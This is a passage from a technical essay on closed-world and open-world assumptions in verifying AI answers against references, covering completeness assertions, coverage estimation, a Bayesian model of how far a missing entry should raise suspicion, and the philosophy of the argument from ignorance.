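*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms "closed-world" and "open-world" to checkers that can only accept or reject a claim. A closed-world checker rejects claims that the evidence does not settle, and an open-world checker accepts them.

A claim rejected by a checker that accepts only what the reference supports is not necessarily false. Suppose the reference never mentions Dr Lund. The checker rejects both "Dr Lund won the prize" and "Dr Lund did not win the prize", but they cannot both be false. Reiter's version avoids this problem because it denies only positive atomic facts. It adds the denial that Dr Lund won, which supports the second claim.

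Anyone who applies closed-world reasoning to AI answers has to know which facts the reference would record. *Complete Knowledge Assumption* describes a system in which users enter only the switches that are up, and the program assumes the rest are down. The claim "switch 1 is down" then has no entry of its own, and it is true because there is no entry for "switch 1 is up".

The prompt in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) uses one label, "NOT_SUPPORTED", for both missing and contradicted claims. A developer who shows users that label as "false" is making the closed-world assumption, perhaps without noticing.

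Written out, the inference from absence to falsehood has two premises:

1. If the claim were true, the reference would entail it.
2. The reference does not entail it.
3. Therefore the claim is false.

The argument is valid. Its first premise applies Reiter's condition of total knowledge to a single claim. The reference only has to be complete about the kind of fact being claimed, which is called local completeness. The second premise can also fail, for example when the checker misses an entry that lists the person under a different name.

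Flagging a claim as suspect requires less than denying it. If true claims of that kind appear in the reference more often than false ones do, a missing entry makes the claim more doubtful. Dr Lund's absence from a list that contains half of all prizewinners and few people who never won would justify flagging the claim that Dr Lund won a prize, but not denying it. Even this weaker premise sometimes fails. A timetable never records where lecturers were born, so a true claim about Dr Lund's birthplace is as sure to be missing as a false one, and its absence is no reason for suspicion.

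Some writing on AI errors uses "open world" in a different sense. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025), for example, uses it to mean an unbounded environment in which past regularities may not hold.

### Whether language models follow the stated assumption

When the checker is a language model, it also has to apply the assumption it is given. *ClosureBench* tests this with 320 small scenarios, each presented under an open-world assumption, a closed-world assumption, and an assumption that is closed only for listed kinds of fact. In one scenario, a rule permits a software service to be deployed if it has passed its tests and has approval. The service has passed its tests, but nothing records whether it has approval. The correct answer to whether it may be deployed is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "no" under the closed-world assumption.

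In 192 of the scenarios, the right answer can change with the assumption. The benchmark counts the share of these for which a model gets all three conditions right. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 99.3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 77.4% and Llama 4 Scout 18.2%. Scout's accuracy over all the questions was 71%, only one percentage point above that of a program that always treats absence the same way. The most common failure was to answer "unknown" even though the prompt declared the relevant facts complete. The scenarios come from templates and state every rule explicitly, and none of the six models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the scores are a poor guide to how the leading models handle real documents.

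Some models also gave wrong answers when the assumption changed during a conversation. The prompt first declared no facts complete, then all of them, then a smaller set. Nearly every model switched correctly from "unknown" to "false" at the second step. The answer should have stayed "false" at the third step if the smaller set still covered the fact in question, but Mistral Medium 3.5 went back to "unknown" in a third of these cases and Scout in 97%.

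Min and colleagues found the opposite tendency when models had to work out from a description whether the evidence was complete. With no instructions about absence, Google's Gemma-4-12B answered "no" in 76% of the cases in which the evidence didn't settle the question, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 41%. Explaining the rule cut these rates to 45% and 13%, but it also made Claude Haiku withhold a justified "no" more often, in 20% of cases instead of 12%.

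## Establishing which parts of a knowledge base are complete

Few references contain every true fact about their subject, but many contain every fact of some particular kind. An encyclopedia may list all the members of the United Nations but only a few of the bridges in each country. A checker could apply Reiter's closed-world assumption to claims about membership and the open-world assumption to claims about bridges. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* calls such rules partial-closed world assumptions. To use them, a checker needs information about where the reference is complete, and most references come with little or none.

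### Completeness and coverage

The survey compares a knowledge base K with an imaginary ideal one, K*, which contains every true fact in the domain. A selection σ picks out the facts of one kind, such as all the awards that Marie Curie won, and σ(K) is the set of such facts in K. The knowledge base is complete for σ if:

σ(K) = σ(K*)

Its coverage for σ, which the survey calls recall, is the number of facts it has divided by the number it should have:

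coverage = |σ(K)| / |σ(K*)|

Completeness is therefore coverage of 100%. Both definitions assume that everything in K is true. Otherwise a list of ten winners could have the right length but include someone who never won in place of a real winner.

The ideal knowledge base also has to be well defined, and for some relations it isn't. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks also counts as one of his hobbies, so nobody can say whether a list of his hobbies is complete. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of India's official languages, some of which are official only in certain regions. Selections with a sharp boundary, such as the mountains above 1,000 metres in one country, don't have this problem.

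### Stating that a list is complete

The most direct way to establish completeness is for someone who knows the records to declare it. A completeness assertion states that the knowledge base contains every fact in a specified set. For example, given the assertion that all of Marie Curie's doctoral students are listed, a checker can reject the claim that she supervised Louis de Broglie if he is not on the list. The assertion covers only her students, so the checker can't use it to reject a claim that she won an award missing from the knowledge base.

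A cardinality assertion gives the number of true facts without naming them. The survey's example is that Curie won 37 awards. Its sample knowledge base records two of them, the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal, so coverage is 2/37, or about 5.4%. Nearly all true claims about her awards would be missing from this knowledge base. If it listed all 37, the checker could reject a claim about any other award.

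Some public references already contain both kinds of assertion. The survey shows a Wikipedia statement about the completeness of a list of Argentinian Nobel laureates and a similar IMDb statement about a film's cast. Volunteers who edit Wikidata, a large knowledge base, can record that a person has no value for a relation, for example that the person has no children.

Counts also appear in ordinary text, as in "Curie won 37 awards in her lifetime". The survey describes a project that used 30 hand-written patterns to find statements of how many children a person has. It extracted counts for 86,200 people in Wikidata, which listed all the children of only 2.65% of them.

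Writers can also imply that a list is complete. Someone who reads that Marie Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school will normally assume she had no other children. Programs trained to recognise such passages have had moderate success, and they do better with paragraphs than with single sentences because writers often spread a list over several sentences. This matters for grounded answers because many of them rely on prose documents with no formal assertions of completeness.

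### Gaining and losing completeness

A program can also make its own completeness assertions when it has just examined everything they cover. In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) built this ability into a software agent that carried out tasks on Unix computers. The agent began with an empty database and worked under the open-world assumption.

In Unix, the command "ls -a" lists every file in a directory. Suppose the agent runs it on the directory /tex and finds paper.tex and proofs.tex. It can now conclude that a file called foo is not there. Instead of storing each such denial, it stores one statement in a second database:

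LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex))

LCW stands for local closed-world information. The statement means that, for every file f in /tex, the main database contains the fact that f is in /tex.

To answer a question, the agent first looks for the fact in the main database. If it finds nothing, it checks whether its local closed-world (LCW) statements cover the question. The answer is "false" if they do and "unknown" if they don't.

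The agent's own actions can create or destroy this information. Deleting every file in /tex gives it complete information about the directory's contents, whatever it knew before. But if the agent knows the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one, it no longer knows that file's length, and its information is incomplete. Moving a new file into the directory can have the same effect, because the agent may not know the file's length until it measures it. Moving a file out preserves completeness, since the agent still knows the lengths of all the remaining files.

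Golden and colleagues ran the agent on two sets of file searches and relocations, with and without LCW statements.

| Problem set | LCW statements | Plans examined | Steps executed | Processor time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | Yes | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | No | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | Yes | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | No | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

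Without the statements, the agent ran out of time on eight problems in the first set and one in the second. It searched the same places repeatedly, running 16 unnecessary "ls" commands in a typical file search. The difference was largest in the set with unsolvable problems, because an agent that cannot conclude that a file does not exist has no reason to stop searching.

These figures measure saved effort, not how often the agent's denials were correct. The planning method assumed that the agent's information was right and that nobody else changed the files without the agent noticing. The working agent relaxed this assumption by attaching expiry times to its records, including its LCW statements.

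Completeness statements of this kind are also fragile. In Etzioni, Golden and Weld's fuller 1997 account, an agent has local closed-world information about a formula only if it knows whether every instance is true or false. Babaian and Schmolze (2000), in *PSIPLAN*, point out that a single unknown instance therefore invalidates the whole statement. If an agent knows whether each file in /tex is a PostScript file, except for one called fig, it must discard the statement, along with everything it had ruled out about the other files. Babaian and Schmolze instead allow exceptions, so the agent can record that it has found all the PostScript files, except that fig may be one too.

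Exceptions to an assumption of completeness are useful when a source reliably misses some kinds of thing. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, 2000) describes a drone that films a region and assumes that it has seen every moving vehicle there except grey ones. It remains unknown whether the drone has seen a particular grey car.

### Bounding an answer from both sides

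Databases can use the same idea without an agent that gathers its own information. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* (Cortés-Calabuig, Denecker and colleagues, 2007) starts with a computer science department's telephone list, which has every number for the department's members but is incomplete for outside collaborators.

Bart Delvaux is a member, and the list gives one number for him. If someone claims he has a different number, the right answer is "no". Leen Desmet belongs to the philosophy department, so the answer to the same kind of claim about her is "unknown". The list has no number for David Finner, a biologist, but he may well have one.

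Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues write the completeness assertion as:

LCWA(Tel(x, y), Dept(x, CS))

This means that if x belongs to computer science and has the number y, the list contains that number. They call the condition Dept(x, CS) the "window of expertise". If the condition is always true, the list is complete for everyone and the assertion amounts to Reiter's closed-world assumption. If it is never true, we get the open-world assumption.

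A question to such a database has certain answers, which follow from its entries and assertions, and possible answers, which these don't rule out. Suppose someone asks which of the four people on record have a telephone number. Desmet, Delvaux and a third person, Tom Demans, are certain answers because the list has numbers for them. Finner is only a possible answer, so the true total is three or four. If Finner were in computer science, the database would rule him out and the total would be three.

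These sets correspond to the three verdicts: certain answers are supported, impossible answers are contradicted, and answers that are possible but not certain are "not found".

Computing the exact sets can be too slow for a large database, so Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues give a faster method that may return too few certain answers and too many possible ones. If the entries and assertions are correct, the method never rejects a true claim, though it may fail to reject some false ones.

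The records that show where a completeness assertion applies can themselves be incomplete. If the database has no department for a person, the checker cannot tell whether the person is in computer science, so a missing number does not show that the person has none. In practice, a completeness assertion about one table is often useful only if another table is good enough to show where it applies.

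### Inferring completeness from the entries

When nobody has declared any part of a knowledge base complete, patterns in its entries can suggest which parts are. Galárraga and colleagues tested several rules based on such patterns on Wikidata and YAGO, another large general knowledge base. Each rule predicts whether the knowledge base lists every value for a given subject and relation, such as all of Barack Obama's children.

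To score the predictions, the researchers needed to know which entries were complete. If a relation must have exactly one value, an entry with a value is complete. For most other relations, they paid people to look for further values on the first four web pages that a search returned. Three people judged each case, and the researchers kept only the 55% of cases in which all three agreed. An entry labeled "complete" in this way is one for which three people found no more values on four pages, so the label is also inferred from absence.

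The table shows how often some of the rules were right when they predicted that a subject's entries in YAGO were complete. The "everything complete" column gives the share of subjects whose entries were complete, which is how often a rule would be right if it predicted completeness for every subject.

| Relation | Everything complete | At least one value listed | No change between editions | Popular subject | Combined rules |
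|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 16% | 100% | 33% | 73% | 100% |
| Citizenship | 2% | 97% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| Director of a film | 25% | 93% | 90% | 91% | 100% |
| Place of graduation | 80% | 70% | 82% | 89% | 77% |
| Children | 55% | 36% | 70% | 78% | 65% |
| Spouses, past and present | 38% | 84% | 51% | 66% | 29% |

The safest rule applies to relations that can have only one value. A person has one birthplace, so an entry that gives Marie Curie's as Warsaw rules out every other city. This rule gives a wrong result only if the entry is wrong, but it can't be applied when no birthplace is recorded, and Wikidata had one for only 36% of people. It also fails for relations that usually, but not always, have one value. The survey's sample entry for Curie lists her Polish citizenship but omits her Russian and French citizenships, so a checker that treated citizenship as single-valued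 would wrongly reject claims that she held either.

The partial completeness assumption extends the rule to relations with several values. It treats an entry as complete if the knowledge base lists at least one value, and makes no prediction if it lists none. It would therefore wrongly treat an entry that listed only one of Obama's two children as complete. Such mistakes were common. When at least one child was listed, YAGO listed all of them only 36% of the time, and Wikidata only 15%. The share of complete entries across all people was higher, at just over half, probably because many people without a listed child have no children, so their empty entries are complete.

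For some relations, knowing how many values to expect shows whether an entry is complete. Everyone has two parents, for example. In YAGO, predicting that a person's list of parents was complete if it had at least one name was right only 37% of the time, but requiring two names made the prediction right every time.

Another rule treats an entry as complete if it has stopped changing. Galárraga and colleagues compared the oldest edition of YAGO with the newest and predicted that an entry was complete if its values were the same in both. This worked well for film directors, but for citizenship the prediction was right only 2% of the time. An entry that was empty in both editions also counts as unchanged, so the rule cannot distinguish a finished list from one that nobody started.

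Popularity is also a plausible sign of completeness, because well-known subjects attract more editors. The researchers counted the 5% of subjects with the most facts in the knowledge base as popular. These subjects tended to have better entries, but even they usually lacked a citizenship in YAGO and parents in Wikidata. Editors may add dozens of facts about a famous person without recording the one that a claim concerns. The rule also identifies very few of the complete entries, because so few subjects qualify as popular.

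### Combining the signals

Galárraga and colleagues then used a program called AMIE to learn which signals worked for which relation. They trained it on 80% of the checked cases and tested the resulting rules on the rest. Some rules used facts about other relations. For example, a person in YAGO's class of living people cannot have a missing place of death, while a person with a date of death but no place of death must have an incomplete entry.

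The researchers scored the combined rules by F1, which is high only if most predictions of completeness are right and the rules find most of the complete entries. The score was above 90% for more than half of the relations in each knowledge base. It was 100% for birthplaces. For children it was 78% in YAGO and 73% in Wikidata, and for spouses only 46% in YAGO and 55% in Wikidata. The survey reports 90% to 100% for every relation except spouses, which is more favourable than the original results.

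A rule can also get a high F1 without distinguishing complete entries from incomplete ones. For some difficult relations, including places of graduation, AMIE learned to predict that every entry was complete. In Wikidata, this prediction was right for 76% of people and found every complete entry, so the F1 was 87%. But it doesn't help a checker decide whose missing degree is suspicious.

When a checker uses completeness to reject claims, the share of correct predictions matters more than F1, because each wrong prediction can make the checker reject a true claim. The combined rules did worst on spouses, where only 29% of their predictions were correct in YAGO and 38% in Wikidata. The partial completeness assumption was correct 84% of the time in YAGO and 88% in Wikidata, but it found only 4% of the complete entries. A checker should therefore probably use that assumption for the few people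 with a listed spouse and infer nothing about the rest. Galárraga and colleagues remark that guessing whether someone is married is nearly impossible even for a human.

### Estimating how much is missing

Sometimes it is enough to know roughly what share of the facts a list contains. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals they cannot all catch. In an example from the survey, a biologist catches seven fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. The next day, 40% of the fish in a second catch have marks. If that share holds for the whole pond, the seven marked fish are 40% of the population, so the pond contains about 17 fish.

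The two samples have to come from the world, because samples drawn from a knowledge base could not include facts that it lacks. In *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019) treat people's edits to Wikidata as such samples. For example, each month in which an edit mentions a particular volcano counts as one sighting of it.

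Let n be the total number of sightings, D the number of different items sighted, and f₁ the number sighted exactly once. The estimated true number of items is:

N = D / (1 − f₁/n)

The fraction f₁/n estimates the chance that the next sighting will be of something new. If every item so far has turned up only once, every sighting has been of something new, and the estimated total is infinite. If every item has turned up at least twice, f₁ is zero and the formula treats the list as complete.

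The remaining share, 1 − f₁/n, is the estimated chance that the next sighting will be of an item already seen. If every item is equally likely to appear, that chance is also D/N. Setting the two equal gives the formula.

Suppose a knowledge base lists 900 lighthouses, all of which appear in its edit history. The history contains 2,300 sightings (n), and 230 of the lighthouses appear only once (f₁). Then f₁/n is 0.1 and N is 900/0.9, so about 1,000 lighthouses exist and coverage is about 90%.

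The estimate assumes that the number of items is fixed and that each sighting is an independent random draw in which an item can turn up again. The chance of sighting an item must stay the same over time, and this formula also requires that chance to be equal for all items. Editors return to famous subjects and may never mention obscure ones, which tends to make the estimate too low.

Luggen and colleagues tested this formula and several variants on eight kinds of item whose true number they could get from another source. Wikidata had 6,256 of the 6,258 municipalities in the Czech Republic, and the estimates settled close to the true number. But it had only 63 of the 93 cathedrals in Mexico, and over the last months of the data the formula's estimate was within about 2% of 63. The estimate therefore made the list look almost complete when nearly a third of the cathedrals were missing, probably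 because editors kept returning to the same 63.

The estimate can also be too high. When someone imports a large batch of items, many of them appear only once in the history, and f₁ rises sharply. This inflated the estimates for Vincent van Gogh's paintings for a time. One variant limits the effect by capping f₁, and it is one of the two that the researchers recommend for incomplete lists.

Without an edit history, the numbers in the entries can sometimes be used to calculate a minimum number of missing entries. In many collections of figures, such as town populations, about 30% begin with the digit 1 and progressively fewer begin with higher digits, a pattern called Benford's law. If the populations in a knowledge base don't fit this pattern, one can calculate how many towns to add to restore it. The survey notes that this number is a lower bound only if the real populations follow the law.

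Even an accurate estimate of coverage doesn't show which facts are missing, so it cannot by itself justify rejecting a claim.

### Marking Dr Lund's records

The university in the earlier example could now decide whether to attach a completeness assertion to each of its three records. The timetable lists every course, but it may not name every lecturer on a shared course. If the university's rule also requires departments to name them all, it can mark the timetable as complete for who teaches what, and Dr Lund's absence then refutes the claim that she teaches Statistics 201.

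The university should not mark the list of prizes as complete. If the list showed an earlier prize for Dr Lund, the partial completeness assumption would suggest that it contained all her prizes, but staff who remembered to enter one may have forgotten another. A count of the prizes awarded would be more useful. If the university knows that it awarded 20 prizes in 2023 and the list has 12, coverage for that year is 60%. The list could still refute the claim that Dr Lund won the 2023 teaching prize if there is only one such prize each year and the list shows someone else as the winner.

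The room directory can be complete for a limited group. If staff check every office at each update, the university can mark the directory as complete for people who had an office in the building last September. If the university has no record of whether Dr Lund had arrived by then, the checker should return "not found".

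## How far a missing entry should raise suspicion

A claim's absence from an incomplete record, such as the university's list of prizes, can make the claim more doubtful without refuting it. How much more doubtful it becomes depends on the share of claims that are false overall and on four properties of the reference and the checker.

### The formula

Let p be the share of an assistant's claims of a given kind that are false. Let c be coverage, here the share of the assistant's true claims that the reference contains, and let r be the chance that the checker finds an entry that exists. For a false claim, let s be the chance that the checker marks it as supported, and d the chance that the checker marks it as contradicted.

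The checker supports a true claim if the entry exists and it finds the entry, which has probability cr. If we ignore true claims that it wrongly marks as contradicted, it returns "not found" for the remaining 1 − cr. For false claims, the share that remains is 1 − s − d. Weighting these shares by the numbers of false and true claims gives the odds that a claim not found is false:

odds = p/(1 − p) × (1 − s − d)/(1 − cr)

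The first fraction is the prior odds, before anyone checks. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often false and true claims come back as "not found". If the ratio is 1, the missing entry does not change the odds. Odds of x to 1 correspond to a probability of x/(1 + x).

If c and r are both 1, the checker finds every true claim, so any claim it doesn't find is false, which is Reiter's closed-world assumption. If the reference never records facts of this kind, c is 0, and the ratio is 1 as long as the checker also never supports or contradicts a false claim, as with Dr Lund's birthplace and the timetable.

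### Worked cases

Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false (p = 0.05). The checker finds 95% of the entries that exist (r = 0.95) and passes 2% of false claims (s = 0.02), and the reference never contradicts a claim (d = 0).

If the reference covers 98% of true claims, it lacks 19 of the 950, and the checker misses about 47 of the rest. The checker therefore fails to find 66 true claims and 49 false ones, so 43% of the claims it doesn't find are false. If coverage is 50%, it fails to find 499 true claims and the same 49 false ones, so 9% of the claims it doesn't find are false.

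Improving the search is worthwhile only where coverage is high. If the checker finds every existing entry (r = 1), only 19 true claims are missing at 98% coverage, and the share of missing claims that are false rises from 43% to 72%. At 50% coverage, 475 true claims are still missing and the share stays at 9%. The likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/(1 − c), so an absence can at most double the odds that a claim is false at 50% coverage, but can multiply them by up to 50 at 98%.

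Even with good coverage, a flagged claim may still be more likely true than false. If one claim in 20 is false, coverage must reach 94.8% before a flagged claim is probably false, assuming a perfect search. If the search misses one entry in 20, coverage must reach 99.8%.

| Claims that are false (p) | Coverage (c) | Entries the checker finds (r) | False claims contradicted (d) | False among claims not found |
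|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 95% | 0% | 43% |
| 5% | 98% | 100% | 0% | 72% |
| 5% | 50% | 95% | 0% | 9% |
| 5% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 9% |
| 5% | 98% | 95% | 60% | 22% |
| 30% | 50% | 95% | 0% | 44% |

GPT-5.4's flags under the faithfulness prompt, in the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, are a real example of a low ratio. They caught 99% of the wrong answers but also 76% of the correct ones, so the ratio was only about 1.3. (Those flags combined contradicted answers with unsupported ones.)

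The coverage in the formula can also differ from the coverage of the knowledge base as a whole. Assistants probably mention well-known facts more often than obscure ones, and references are more likely to contain well-known facts. Coverage estimates based on all facts of some kind, such as the estimates in the previous section, could therefore be too low for the claims an assistant makes.

### Claims that the reference could have contradicted

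In the fifth row of the table, the reference contradicts 60% of false claims. Of the 50 false claims, the checker now marks 30 as contradicted, passes one and fails to find 19. It also still fails to find 66 true claims, so only 22% of the claims not found are false. The checker still stops 49 of the 50 false claims, but a developer who looks only at the "not found" group could wrongly conclude that it has become worse, because most of the false claims are now marked as contradicted instead.

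For facts that can have only one value, this effect can remove the suspicion altogether. Suppose an assistant states Marie Curie's birthplace. If the checker finds the birthplace in the reference, it will mark a true claim as supported and a false one as contradicted. It returns "not found" only if the reference lacks the birthplace or the checker overlooks it, and either is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. In the formula, d equals cr and s is zero, so the ratio is 1. By contrast, a list of other prizes doesn't contradict an invented one, so the invented prize's absence from the list may be the only sign that something is wrong.

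### Obscure subjects

Language models tend to make more errors about obscure subjects, which references also tend to cover less well. In the last row of the table, 30% of claims are false and coverage is 50%. Of the claims not found, 44% are false, almost the same share as for the well-covered subjects in the first row.

The two figures have different causes. In the first row, the missing entry raised the probability of an error from 5% to 43%. For the obscure subjects, the increase was only from 30% to 44%, so most of the reason for doubt existed before the search. A "not found in the reference" flag would look the same in both cases, although a student asking about an obscure subject should have been careful even without it.

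Tests that mix obscure subjects with better-known ones can exaggerate how much information a flag adds. With equal numbers of claims about each, 17.5% of all claims are false, compared with 44% of claims flagged as missing from the knowledge base. Part of this difference arises because a larger share of the flagged claims are about obscure subjects.

In the obscure case, finding an entry is much more informative than not finding one. Of every 1,000 claims, the checker supports about 333 true ones and 6 false ones, so the chance that a supported claim is false is about 2%, down from 30% before the check. A reference with many gaps can therefore be good at confirming claims even when a missing entry is only weak evidence against them.

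### The argument from ignorance

Philosophers call the inference from missing evidence the argument from ignorance, and logic textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, contrast the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. Most people would reject the first, but the second is reasonable if researchers have tested the drug properly.

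The philosopher Douglas Walton explained the difference by a premise the speaker usually leaves unstated: "If this were true, I would have evidence of it." This is the first premise of the argument in the section on logic, applied to a person instead of a reference. In the formula, it means cr is 1.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, extends Walton's account to cases where the premise is only probable. Someone in a snowbound cabin who looks outside and sees no bear tracks has evidence that no bear has visited, because tracks are more likely if one has. But not seeing tracks is no evidence if the person never looked, or if a friend in the cabin always covers them up. Similarly, the missing entry for Dr Lund's prize is no evidence against the prize if the checker never searched the list, or if Dr Lund has left and the university deletes the prizes of staff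 who leave.

Stephens concludes that absence of evidence is evidence of absence whenever the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true, someone has searched for the evidence, and the hypothesis was not already certain. If the reference never contradicts claims, the first condition reduces to cr > s, meaning that the checker supports true claims more often than false ones. Almost any working checker meets this condition. The checker in the half-coverage case meets it easily, yet 91% of the claims it doesn't find are true. Stephens acknowledges that the argument shows only which way belief should move, not how far.

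Elliott Sober's 2009 article on the same saying addresses how strongly an absence counts as evidence. Sober uses the law of likelihood, by which an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities gives the strength of the evidence. For claims not found, that ratio is the second fraction in the formula. In one of Sober's examples, if finding a fossil intermediate between two living species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one is evidence that they don't. But this evidence can be extremely weak, because few organisms leave fossils that anyone finds. Suppose scientists would find an intermediate fossil one time in a thousand if there was a common ancestor, and never otherwise. Failing to find one then multiplies the odds against a common ancestor by only 1/0.999, or about 1.001. Similarly, a claim's absence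 from a reference with very low coverage is only weak evidence against the claim.

Sober's ratio leaves out the prior odds, which a reader needs to judge whether a particular claim is probably false. Hahn and colleagues include them, and their equation matches the formula here when d is zero. They compare the argument from ignorance with its positive counterpart, in which someone accepts a claim because a test found evidence for it. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. With coverage of 98% and the other numbers unchanged, finding an entry makes the claim 98% likely to be true, while not finding one makes it 93% likely to be false. If coverage drops to 50%, the first probability falls only to 96%, but the second falls to 65%.

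Hahn and colleagues also use the example of a staff picnic to show that completeness comes in degrees. The organiser, asked whether a colleague called Smith is coming, answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. This answer is worthless if nobody has replied yet, but if everyone has replied, it means that Smith is coming. In between, its value depends on the share of staff who have replied. If a fifth of the staff will stay away and half of those have said so, Smith's silence doubles the odds that he is coming, from 4:1 to 8:1.

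Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason this way by asking 73 students and staff to read short dialogues and rate from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58, against 3.21 for unreliable ones. Arguments for positive conclusions averaged 4.53 and those for negative ones 4.27, so the source's reliability mattered much more. In a second experiment, 72 students judged inferences from a train timetable, a library catalogue, newspaper archives and hospital notes. They always found a missing statement less convincing than a direct positive one, but the size of the difference varied with the kind of record.

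The ghost argument may therefore have the same form as some good arguments. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, describe the textbook examples as weak rather than unsound. That fits the formula, which has no fixed line between a fallacy and a good inference.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

People often reject surprising news because they think they would have heard about it if it were true. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this reasoning in his 2010 book *Relying on Others* and in a 2011 chapter, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. Bayruns García's *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* illustrates it with Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She hasn't seen this in the news, so she concludes that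 her colleague is wrong.

Goldberg gives five conditions that together make such a conclusion reliable. Each has a counterpart in the check of an AI answer.

| Goldberg's condition | What it requires | Counterpart in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Source existence | Someone reports on matters of this kind | c is above zero |
| Reliable coverage | The source regularly discovers and publishes such facts | c is high |
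| Sufficient interval | The source has had time to discover and report the fact | c is high for facts this recent |
| Silence | The person has come across no report | The verdict is "not found" |
| Receptivity | The person would have come across a report | r is high |

None of these conditions concerns p, the share of claims that are false to begin with. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, combine the first three into the condition that, for a high proportion of statements, a source provides evidence for a statement if and only if the statement is true. When a source meets this condition, they argue, lacking evidence good enough to justify believing a statement is itself evidence good enough to justify denying it.

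The first worked case casts doubt on treating absence as a warning sign in AI answers. The checker supports 93% of true claims and withholds support from 98% of false ones, yet 57% of the claims it doesn't support are true. The principle works much better for rumours of war, most of which are false. If nine in ten such rumours were false, 99% of those the same checker didn't support would be false. An assistant that is usually right gives its user a reason to believe each claim, and a missing entry has to outweigh that reason.

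Good coverage of one kind of fact also doesn't guarantee good coverage of another. Bayruns García describes Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s, who hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers in a colleague's neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. Jim rejects the claim because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. The claim is true, but racial injustice has kept it out of the news. Jim wrongly assumes that his sources cover police misconduct as well as they cover other subjects. A developer would make a similar mistake by measuring how well an encyclopedia covers politicians and using that figure for nurses.

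Coverage also falls as claims become more detailed. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, imagines a video claiming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause 2.45 to 3.98 degrees Celsius of warming, rather than the 2.5 to 4 estimated by the UN's climate panel. A viewer can't dismiss this just because no newspaper has reported it, since newspapers would probably ignore so small a revision even if experts had accepted it. Levy thinks that dismissing unreported claims protects people's beliefs about the broad outlines of important subjects, but not about esoteric topics or precise details. Many claims in AI answers are precise details, so a reference may cover an assistant's main points well but lack many of its dates and figures.

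### Putting a ceiling on the probability of a missing fact

Some databases store the probability that each fact is true. One is NELL, which builds its knowledge base automatically from web pages. *Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck, 2016) notes that such systems keep only their most probable facts. In NELL, 99% of entries had a probability above 0.91. Keeping all possible facts would be impractical, because storing a probability for every possible pair of siblings among 7 billion people would take 196 exabytes.

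The usual method gives every missing fact a probability of zero. Ceylan and colleagues point out that this conflicts with how systems such as NELL learn. Under Bayes' theorem, no amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero, yet NELL regularly adds facts that it previously lacked. They propose giving each missing fact a probability somewhere between zero and a ceiling, λ. A natural choice for λ is the threshold below which the system discards facts.

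The answer to a question is then a range of probabilities. If the question contains no negation, setting the probability of every missing fact to zero gives the lower bound, and setting it to λ gives the upper bound.

Their example database gives a probability of 0.9 that Will Smith appeared in the film *Ali* and 0.6 that Jada Pinkett Smith did, but it has no entry for them as a couple. Are they a couple who both appeared in *Ali*? The method treats the facts as independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied. With λ set to 0.3, the bounds are:

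lower bound = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0 = 0

upper bound = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162

For Billy Bob Thornton and Jennifer Aniston, all three facts are missing, so the upper bound is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. A closed-world database would give zero for both couples, even though it contains two of the three facts needed for the first couple and none for the second.

The upper bound becomes less useful when the answer to a question could be yes in many ways. Suppose we ask whether Thornton and Aniston are a couple who appeared together in any film, and the database covers 100 films but lists neither of them in any. The method allows a probability of 0.09 that they appeared together in each film, which makes it almost certain that they appeared together in at least one. The upper bound rises from 0.027 for a single film to almost 0.3 for any film, even though the database has no evidence for any part of the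 answer.

Friedman and Van den Broeck (2019), in *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases*, found that upper bounds are often close to 1 for this reason. In an example with 500 people, they ask whether any scientist lives in Springfield. The closed-world answer is zero, while the open-world upper bound differs from 1 by only 10⁻¹⁹¹. They propose limiting the average probability across a whole table. If at most 5% of people can be scientists and at most 0.5% can live in Springfield, the upper bound falls to 0.96. For Los Angeles, where the limit is 50%, it stays extremely close to 1. Adding these limits can also make easy questions hard to compute.

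The university could set such a limit using the number of prizes it awards. In the earlier example, its list for 2023 had 12 of the 20 winners. If it has 500 lecturers, the other eight winners are among the 488 not on the list, so a randomly chosen lecturer from that group has a 1.6% chance of having won.

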